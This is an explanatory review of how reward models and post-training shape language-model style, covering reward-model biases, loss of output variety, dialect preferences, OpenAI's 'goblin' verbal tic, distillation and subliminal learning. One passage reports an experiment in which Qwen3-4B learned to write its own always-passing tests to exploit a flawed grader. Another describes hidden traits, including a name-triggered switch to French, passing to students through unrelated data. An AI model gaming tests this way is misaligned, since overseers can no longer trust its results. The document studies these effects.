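In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models accurately reflect what raters want for five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add more of one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. To add jargon, for example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". They then had the answer rewritten again to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and side effects of rewriting would matter less.

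People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. On average, they slightly disliked the features, with a correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and being the preferred version. A strong reward model favoured them, with a correlation of +0.36. Across all models and features, the version a model preferred differed from the human majority's choice in about 40% of cases. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

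The training data partly explains this. The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, the dataset used to train the study's four reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with real expertise, so raters could prefer an answer without liking its vocabulary. A reward model can't easily separate expertise from jargon using such comparisons, and it may learn to reward the jargon itself.

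Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs to try to stop a reward model from favoring answers with a given feature. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and rewrote the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the reward model to score the original preferred answer above the rewritten one.

The new pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeing with the user. The reward models had not favoured either of these last two features more than people did, so the new pairs made them favour both too little. Overall scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that test would not have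 noticed the improvement or the overcorrection.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overcorrection for length. It measured how often five reward models scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one. An older model based on DeBERTa did so 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. For a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate was 81.2% with concise solutions and 56.2% with padded ones. Its developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have created a preference for short ones.

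Reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When correct answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the rate at which the models scored them above confident wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 points. Training a language model with such a reward would discourage hedging even where doubt is justified.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by finding the direction for each one in a reward model's internal activations and removing it. Average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench stayed within a point of its original level.

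These studies measured the reward models and did not train policies against them. The formula for the optimum suggests that the effects could grow in training, but only a training run would show how much.

### Do reward models favour their own family's style?

A reward model is usually trained from an existing language model, so it could plausibly give higher scores to text in that model's style. Fein and colleagues cite work by Malik and colleagues in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

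Fein and colleagues' own test gave less clear results. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the other nine. This measures how strongly the answer has that model's style, because being likely under all ten models doesn't raise the value. They then compared these values with each reward model's scores.

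The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size, though individual ones reached 0.37. For all five reward models, including the two built on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest positive correlation was with the style of Qwen2.5-7B. The two Llama-based models had correlations of 0.27 and 0.25 with that style, compared with 0.11 and 0.19 with the style of the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest Qwen-based reward model had a slightly negative correlation with the style of Qwen3-0.6B, a model from the same family as its base.

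Reward models therefore respond to the styles of particular models, but not always to their own. This could be because preference datasets contain many answers from a few popular model families. Another possible reason is that answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B are better. The study controlled for how likely an answer was in general but not for how good it was.

If the style earns the extra reward, preference training could spread one model's habits to models that were never trained on its text. A developer who trains several products against the same reward model would push them all toward the same style.

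### Which stage removes variety?

Several studies attribute the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers, while direct preference optimization reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, produced answers that all had the same meaning.

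Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that where diversity collapses depends on the training data. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model from after each stage. The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but with different data. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure the average distance between the answers' meanings, leaving out the reasoning text.

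The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Trained with RLVR only | – | – | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from that narrowed model and went through more SFT on examples from a wider range of sources, which raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's. DPO then removed much of that gain. DPO had little effect on Think, probably because the preferred and rejected answers were both already close to what the model usually wrote.

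These results fit Skobelev and colleagues' finding that SFT raises or lowers a model's variety towards that of its training text. A model fine-tuned on the output of two models takes on the variety of those two models. The wording of a few thousand examples can also matter. The paper on character names describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

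Rewards may still have contributed to Think's loss of variety through the answers used for SFT. DeepSeek had already trained DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning, partly against learned reward models. If that training narrowed R1's answers, SFT on them would narrow Think's answers too, and the loss would appear in the SFT column. Neither version of Olmo 3 learned mainly from human-written answers, so the comparison can't show how much variety SFT removes when people write the examples.

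The version trained with RLVR alone shows that reward training doesn't have to remove much variety. Its training had no KL penalty, and most of its reward came from checking answers, which didn't involve human taste. But it learned less. Depending on the reward, versions trained this way solved 50 to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

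Losing some of the variety was good, because it came from wrong answers. If a base model gives 16 different answers to an arithmetic problem, most of them are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 57 to 64% of the drop in variety remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems.

Tuning made stories less varied, even though stories have no correct answer to converge on. The base model's 16 stories contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, while those from the tuned models, Think and Instruct, contained about 2.6. A language model used as a judge still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.

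On the story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model had learned to say similar things in many different words. Word counts would not have revealed this loss of variety in meaning.

Turning off Think's reasoning did not bring the variety back. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem only by changing how they use a trained model. The Tulu results suggest this is too pessimistic, since asking for several answers at once recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. But most users ask for one answer, which still depends on the training.

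## Why do models favour some dialects of English?

A model that writes "color" to a British user may be reproducing the balance of dialects in its pretraining text, or later training may have strengthened the preference. Researchers can tell which only by measuring the same preference at several stages of training. They have come closest to this for American and British English, which are both standard varieties with plenty of text. The evidence on African American English is harder to interpret because the training data contains very little of it and many experiments use artificial examples.

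### How DIALIGN scores a text

Counting pairs such as "color" and "colour" misses differences in grammar and phrasing. Americans usually write "on the weekend", for example, while British people write "at the weekend". Nayeem and Rafiei designed the DIALIGN score to cover these differences too. It splits a text into overlapping spans of two to five words and looks up how often each span appears in American and British books from 1950 to 2022. If the two frequencies are $f_A$ and $f_B$, the span counts as evidence for the variety that uses it more, with a weight of

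$$e = \left|\log_2 \frac{f_A}{f_B}\right| \times \frac{|f_A - f_B|}{f_A + f_B}$$

The weight is 1.5 times as large if the span contains a word from the researchers' list of matched American and British pairs.

Suppose "at the weekend" appears 16 times per hundred million words in British books and twice in American ones (these frequencies are invented). The logarithm is −3 and the second factor is 14/18, or 0.78, so the phrase adds 2.33 to the British total. The shorter span "the weekend" adds nothing if both varieties use it equally often. DIALIGN ignores "at the" because it contains only function words.

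Now suppose the text also contains "the traveler", which appears eight times in American books and twice in British ones. This adds $2 \times 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1.8$ to the American total. If nothing else in the text favours either variety, the American share of the evidence is $1.8/(1.8+2.33)$, or 44%, so DIALIGN labels the text British.

DIALIGN correctly labelled 93% of 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC. It labelled about 10% of the BBC passages American and 4% of the HuffPost passages British, so it is slightly biased towards American English. It also labels almost every text American or British, even if the text has no obvious regional features.

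### From training data to answers

The table shows the share of American English at each stage of Nayeem and Rafiei's audit. For the answer stage, they gave ten models 600 questions from Google searches and Reddit and asked for answers of about 50 words in either "English" or "British English".

| Text | Measure | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretraining collections | Spelling pairs | 73–87% |
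| Six pretraining collections | Vocabulary pairs | 61–75% |
| Six pretraining collections | DIALIGN | 72–80% |
| 21 later-training datasets | All pairs | 76% |
| Preference, reward and safety datasets only | All pairs | 81% |
| Answers in "English" | DIALIGN | 66–79% |
| Answers in "British English" | DIALIGN | 30–70% |

By DIALIGN's measure, the default answers are about as American as the pretraining collections. The models therefore seem more likely to have reproduced the skew in their training data than to have increased it. The comparison is rough, though, because the pretraining figures come from 10,000 documents per collection, which differ from the 50-word answers in length and subject.

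The models also always picked the most likely token, which can turn a 75% preference for "color" into 100%. Even a preference that strong could go unnoticed, because many short answers contain no words spelled differently in the two varieties. Counting the spellings in the answers would give a clearer result.

Asking for British English only partly worked. The share of GPT-4o's answers that DIALIGN labelled American fell from 79% to 45% on the search questions and from 77% to 35% on the Reddit questions. For StableLM-2, Velvet and Falcon3, the three smallest models, the share fell by less than 8 percentage points. Some of the answers still labelled American may be British ones that DIALIGN mislabelled.

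### Does later training strengthen the American preference?

Nayeem and Rafiei also compared base and tuned versions of five models. They put the British and American spellings of a word into the same short sentence, such as "The word is colour", and measured the average loss per token. Most tokenizers split British forms into slightly more pieces, so they kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. Every model had a higher loss on the British version of every pair, and the gap was larger after tuning in all five families.

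| Model family | Gap in base version | Gap in tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.303 | 0.420 |

Over a six-token sentence, the base Llama model's gap adds up to 1.13. This makes the American sentence $e^{1.13}$, or 3.1, times as likely as the British one, a split of 76% to 24%. The tuned model's gap adds up to 1.58, a split of 83% to 17%.

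This is the best evidence that later training adds to the preference, but it doesn't show which part of training is responsible. Supervised fine-tuning on very American text is one possible cause. A few huge datasets largely determine the overall figure of 76% for later-training data. If each word pair counts equally instead, American spellings average between 76% and 81% in the three largest datasets, which is within the pretraining range, but over 90% in many of the smaller chat and preference datasets. The effect of fine-tuning may therefore depend on which datasets a developer uses.

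Tuning may also make a model more confident in whatever it already favoured. Multiplying the base Llama model's log-odds by 1.4 would produce the tuned model's gap without any new preference for American English. Researchers could test this by checking whether the gap also grows for word pairs unrelated to region, such as "big" and "large".

The 81% figure for preference, reward and safety data is weak evidence of what raters like. Preference datasets contain both preferred and rejected answers, and if both are 81% American, comparing them doesn't push a model towards either dialect. The comparison would favour American English if American forms were more common in the preferred answers, but the audit can't show whether they were because it counted each dataset as a whole. Even a small difference could matter, since preference training can turn a slight preference in the ratings into a strong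 tendency in the model's writing.

Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that any one stage of model development causes models to favour some dialects. Supporting such a claim would require training the same base model with different data, for example with the American and British forms rebalanced.

### African American English in the training data

Many Black Americans use African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. Speakers can leave out "is", as in "he running", use "be" for habitual actions, as in "he be working", and use more than one negative, as in "ain't nobody".

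In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining collections for documents in African American English. A classifier flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in most of them, and an even smaller share in a collection restricted to educational text. The true shares may be lower, because native speakers who checked a sample of the flagged texts found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

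Filtering made the imbalance worse. One widely used web collection, C4, excludes pages that contain any word from a block list. Based on the published counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as African American English. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most common dialect feature before filtering, but was much less common afterwards. Most of the 16 other quality filters that Deas and colleagues tested were also more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English.

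A base model trained on such a collection inherits a skew that its developers partly created, and correcting it would mean changing the filters.

Base models, which have had no preference training, predict African American English less well. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine of them the same reasoning problems in both varieties. Their average loss per token was 0.56 higher on the African American English versions, which means their perplexity was about 1.75 times as high.

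Elle then computed how training on each problem would change a model's weights. On a scale where 1 means the same direction of change, the two versions of a problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in mainstream English scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a mainstream problem had about the same effect as translating it, with a score of 0.36. The unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and probably share much of its formal style, which may explain their high score. Even so, the result suggests that training on content in one dialect teaches a model much less about the same content in another than readers might assume.

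Splitting dialect words into more tokens is not the main cause. Elle forced nine tuned models to read every problem one character at a time, which removes differences in how the tokenizer splits words. The gap in accuracy between the varieties grew for five models and shrank for four, with no significant change overall.

### Do tuned models "correct" the dialect?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate real tweets from African American English into mainstream English, then split each tweet into an opening and a continuation. After an opening in African American English, every model still gave the mainstream continuation a lower perplexity than the original one.

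Dialect aside, the test favours the mainstream continuations because a language model wrote them, while people wrote the others. Text from one language model tends to be predictable to another, while tweets are full of slang and unusual spellings. A control using mainstream tweets rewritten by Gemini would show how much of the gap comes from the rewriting.

The results varied more when the researchers asked the models to choose between the two continuations. After an opening in African American English, Phi-4 chose the mainstream version 60% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the African American English version 63% of the time. A DeepSeek model chose each about equally often. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether tuning created or changed these preferences.

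### Do reward models penalise African American English?

If reward training pushes models towards mainstream English, reward models should score mainstream answers higher. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this on 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into African American English using hand-written rules. The rules first changed the grammar, then changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

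They first tested whether the reward models still scored the better answer above the worse one. All 17 did so less often on the translated text. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave out the number when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but did the reverse for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

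Both answers in each pair were in the same dialect, so this result reflects the accuracy of the scores rather than a preference for one dialect. A policy trained with less accurate scores could learn to give worse answers to people who write in African American English, even if the policy's own writing style did not change.

Mire and colleagues then compared each answer with its translation. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher on average. The standardised gap (the average difference divided by a standard deviation) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, which is medium to large.

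They repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets and their mainstream rewrites. Only six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. The standardised gaps ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American English.

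The artificial translations may explain the difference. Speakers of African American English gave text produced with the spelling rules an average naturalness rating of only 3 out of 5. The reward models may have given low scores because the text was strange or misspelled, and they might have scored mainstream answers with the same number of random changes similarly low. But the human-written pairs are not a fair test either, because tweets are unlike a chatbot's answers and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt.

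The same problem affects the evidence that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. When the prompt was in translated African American English, all 17 models scored a mainstream answer above one in African American English, with standardised gaps of 0.34 to 0.85. The gaps were similar, from 0.39 to 0.96, when the prompt was in mainstream English. The user's dialect therefore had little effect on the gaps, but the models may have scored mainstream answers higher because no program had altered them.

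Elle found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after a problem in mainstream English and once after the African American English version. Averaged over the models, the answer scored higher after the mainstream version on algorithm problems and after the African American English version on logic and planning problems. Scores did not differ significantly on mathematics. All the effects were small, and every model favoured mainstream English on some tasks and African American English on others.

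Those results can't confirm or contradict Mire and colleagues' findings on steering, because Elle varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. Reinforcement learning compares different answers to the same question. If a reward model adds half a point to every answer because the question is in African American English, the ranking of the answers stays the same, so the extra half point doesn't train the policy to change its dialect.

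In another test, Elle used the reward models to score single tokens as answers to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever" in one word. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models are therefore unlikely to be simply penalising dialect words, though "Calculate" is such an odd answer that its low score may be unrelated to dialect.

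*The Dialect Tax* concludes that disadvantages accumulate at every step of building a model. It shows gaps at every step, including an accuracy gap in current models such as GPT-5.5. But Elle trained no models, so the gaps in tuned models and reward models could have started in pretraining and persisted.

It is therefore plausible, but not established, that reward training makes models favour mainstream English. There is good evidence that African American English is scarce in pretraining data and that base models predict it less well. Reward models clearly score mainstream answers higher than rule-based translations, but not higher than text written by people. None of these studies trained a policy against a reward model and measured its dialect before and after. A convincing experiment would do that with answers written in both varieties by native speakers, and also check how the reward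 model scores mainstream answers with random errors.

### What should a model do when a user writes in dialect?

Even an unbiased model would need some rule for choosing its dialect, such as matching the user's. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues for matching when a model continues or edits someone's writing, because switching to mainstream English replaces the writer's voice.

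The researchers also showed that tuned models can match the dialect better without further training. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activations on the two versions of many texts, then added this average to the activations while the model was running. After an opening in African American English, the adjusted models chose the matching continuation 50 to 66% of the time, up from 30 to 44%. Their choices after mainstream openings changed by no more than 3 percentage points. Three native speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which came from the adjusted models. They judged the adjusted version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%.

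Matching the user's dialect is less popular when the model is writing in its own voice. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) asked 498 speakers of African American English to answer hard questions about short videos. Two simulated assistants offered suggestions, one in mainstream English and one in African American English. Participants who recognised the dialect trusted the mainstream assistant more, found it less frustrating and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. They preferred it overall by a wider margin.

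Some participants found the other assistant relatable or fun. Others thought it sounded forced or seemed to mock Black culture, and one wrote, "I don't like the idea of AI using such language". The assistant used the dialect unprompted in a factual task, so the study doesn't show how people would react if they had chosen the dialect or started the conversation in it. Mire and colleagues cite a similar result from *Finding A Voice* (2025), in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English.

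Poor imitation may account for some of the discomfort. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave three models examples of real African American English and had them continue interviews and tweets. The 228 Black Americans who judged the results found them about as authentic as the human continuations and did not consider them mocking or offensive. But in their separate survey of 104 Black Americans, people tended to want mainstream English in formal settings such as email and were more open to African American English in casual ones. Many wanted to be able to switch between the two. Automatic matching was more acceptable for text messages than for most other uses.

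These findings concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in this debate agrees that a model should understand a question equally well in any dialect. When a model continues or edits a user's text, keeping the user's dialect is the better default, unless the user asks for a change or the setting calls for one. For the model's own answers, survey respondents favoured mainstream English by default, with an option to switch.

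Letting users choose a dialect helps only if the model follows their choice. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked GPT-4o for British English, DIALIGN still labelled more than a third of its answers American, even though British English has a vast written record and using it carries little risk of seeming to mock anyone.

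## How does a rewarded habit spread to answers where it was never rewarded?

Developers sometimes reward a habit in only one setting, such as a personality that users can select. The habit can still appear elsewhere, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights and developers often reuse its answers as training text. OpenAI suspects that both contributed when its models began mentioning goblins.

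### The goblin case

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

The words became more common still with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that many of them came from users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had

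$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

The prompt could explain some of this difference. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared different answers the model gave to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers without them. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would be expected in about half the datasets.

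The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may not have favoured the words themselves. Training would have made the words more common either way. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference in reward was, but even a small one can produce a strong habit.

### Spread through shared weights

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt.

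A simplified picture of a model's last layer shows how this can happen. The score of the word "goblin" is the dot product $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a list of weights for that word and $h$ is a list of activations that represents the text so far. Rewarding "goblin" under the Nerdy prompt adds a multiple of the Nerdy activations $h_N$ to $w$. Under the default prompt, with activations $h_D$, the score then changes by

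$$\Delta s_D = c\,(h_N \cdot h_D)$$

where $c$ is the size of the update. If the two sets of activations are similar, the score rises almost as much under the default prompt as under the Nerdy one.

A habit can spread everywhere and remain heavily concentrated in one personality. Suppose the word's score rises by $\ln 4$ under both prompts, which multiplies its odds by 4. If the word's rate was 1% under the Nerdy prompt and 0.01% under the default prompt (invented figures), the rates become 3.9% and 0.04%. Both have roughly quadrupled, but the word is still about a hundred times as common under the Nerdy prompt.

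The parallel rise is good evidence of spread, but OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward. Some other reward could have favoured creature words in ordinary answers at the same time.

Zhao and colleagues observed this kind of spread in a more controlled reinforcement learning experiment, although their model learned to cheat rather than to write in a certain style. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems under a system prompt that described an expert Python programmer. A flaw in the grader let the model earn full reward by writing its own test that always passed. The original model never submitted a wrong solution with such a test. The trained model did so in 49.8% of answers under the programmer prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward. However, every problem mentioned the test function, so these settings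 were more alike than a Nerdy chat and an ordinary one.

Their goblin experiments used SFT to teach the habit under a "playful" prompt, which was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The habit mostly stayed under that prompt, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's account. They measured spread in percentage points, which can miss a change that matters in a product with a huge number of users. If mentions in ordinary answers rise from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the rate grows tenfold but increases by only 0.009 percentage points.

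Once a habit is part of a model's default style, more training on it in one setting can strengthen it in others too. When Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit under one specific prompt, the word appeared in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under others. They then taught the habit first with no system prompt and again under the specific prompt. The word appeared in 46.4% of answers under other prompts after the first round, and in 68.0% after the second.

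### Spread through reused answers

Developers often save answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1. If the saved answers contain a verbal tic, the next model learns it even if nobody rewards it again.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

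SFT moves a model towards the proportions in its data, so reused answers strengthen a habit only if they contain it more often than the model would produce it anyway. This is likely when the answers are used to train a new model that has learned mainly from human text. If 1% of the examples mention goblins and the new model would otherwise mention them in 0.01% of its answers, imitation alone could make the word up to a hundred times as common. The habit could also strengthen if a developer reused Nerdy answers without the Nerdy prompt.

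OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the tic more common, the tic enters the SFT data, and the model then produces it more readily. OpenAI has shown that the reward favoured the words and that the data contained them, but it doesn't say how many examples did or how GPT-5.5 would have written without those examples. The reused answers are a plausible cause of GPT-5.5's goblins, but the model also started training before OpenAI had found the faulty reward, so it may have been trained on that reward directly.

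### What the fixes did

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The drop didn't require any change to the model's weights. If ordinary answers, with their usual rate of goblin mentions, had replaced all the Nerdy ones, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds.

OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late to affect GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after both changes, so their effect is unknown.

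OpenAI employees noticed the goblin references while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. An instruction like this can suppress the words but leaves the habit in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

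### Do models inherit a teacher's style?

Developers also train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. This practice is called distillation. If students pick up their teachers' style, one model's habits could spread to other products and companies.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's writing. Shared word sequences were an unreliable guide, but students did copy their teachers' part-of-speech templates, which record only the kinds of words in a phrase. For example, "a delicate balance of hope" and "the quiet dignity of work" both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, noun. A filter that deletes "goblin" would not catch a habit of this kind. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found similar inheritance in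 answers to new questions, even after removing formatting marks that the students might have copied.

It is hard to tell how far styles have spread between companies. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. Two models can also share a style because they learned from similar human text or similar ratings.

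### Subliminal learning

A trait can sometimes pass from teacher to student through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
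2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal.
4. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

When the animal was a wolf, a Qwen student trained and tested with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the system prompt called the student ChatGPT instead, the figure reached 97.9%.

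Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher has taken a small training step $\Delta$ in the direction that most increases its liking for wolves. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

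$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta \,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst not against it, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models start from different weights, they have different versions of $J$ and the guarantee doesn't hold. The argument also doesn't directly cover a teacher whose behavior comes only from a prompt, since its weights never changed.

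According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't necessary. They fine-tuned small Pythia models to prefer an animal and trained student models on numbers those models wrote. They also trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of students above all the controls.

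| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

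Some of the hidden signal was the teacher's tendency to use certain numbers more often. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that matched how often the teacher used each number but had no other pattern. These lists reproduced 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

The effect is fragile. In Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment, removing the default system prompt used in training cut the student's mentions of wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that transfer was typically absent with full fine-tuning, but could be strong with adapters or with penalties that limit how the model changes. Some methods for limiting drift might therefore strengthen hidden transfer.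 Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so it doesn't require adapters.

Results also vary between models and traits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), student models trained on a teacher's summaries almost always picked up its preference for whales but never its preference for giraffes.

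More complex habits can sometimes pass from a teacher model to a student model through unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. They trained another student on ordinary written answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters. The student's accuracy at this task rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, even though the researchers had removed answers that mentioned counting or spelling.

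Filtering creature words out of reused answers might therefore not fully remove a goblin habit, especially if the new model starts from the same weights as the old one. None of these studies tested a verbal tic from reward training. Examples that visibly contain the tic are the more obvious danger, and a developer can search for those.

### Similar habits in other models

Users have noticed tics in other companies' models, but the causes are mostly unknown. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Claude kept telling people to go to sleep. An Anthropic employee called this a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models, but didn't give a cause.

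*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on models from eight developers up to October 2026. Users complained of forced rhythm and repeated words in Grok 4.7, and of invented expressions and convoluted sentences in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Some blamed DeepSeek's wording on distillation, an explanation the reviewers call speculative. Several users said recent releases wrote more clearly, but the reviewers found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

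Readers can't tell from complaints like these whether a habit came from a reward, reused answers or another model's text. OpenAI could investigate its models' mentions of goblins because it had the scored answers from reinforcement learning and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, which outsiders rarely see.

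## Why does reasoning text become hard to read when only the answer is rewarded?

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so the wording of a chain of thought can change during training. Researchers disagree about what causes the change and whether a model has to lose accuracy to stay readable.

### Mixed languages, meaningless passages and "Claudish"

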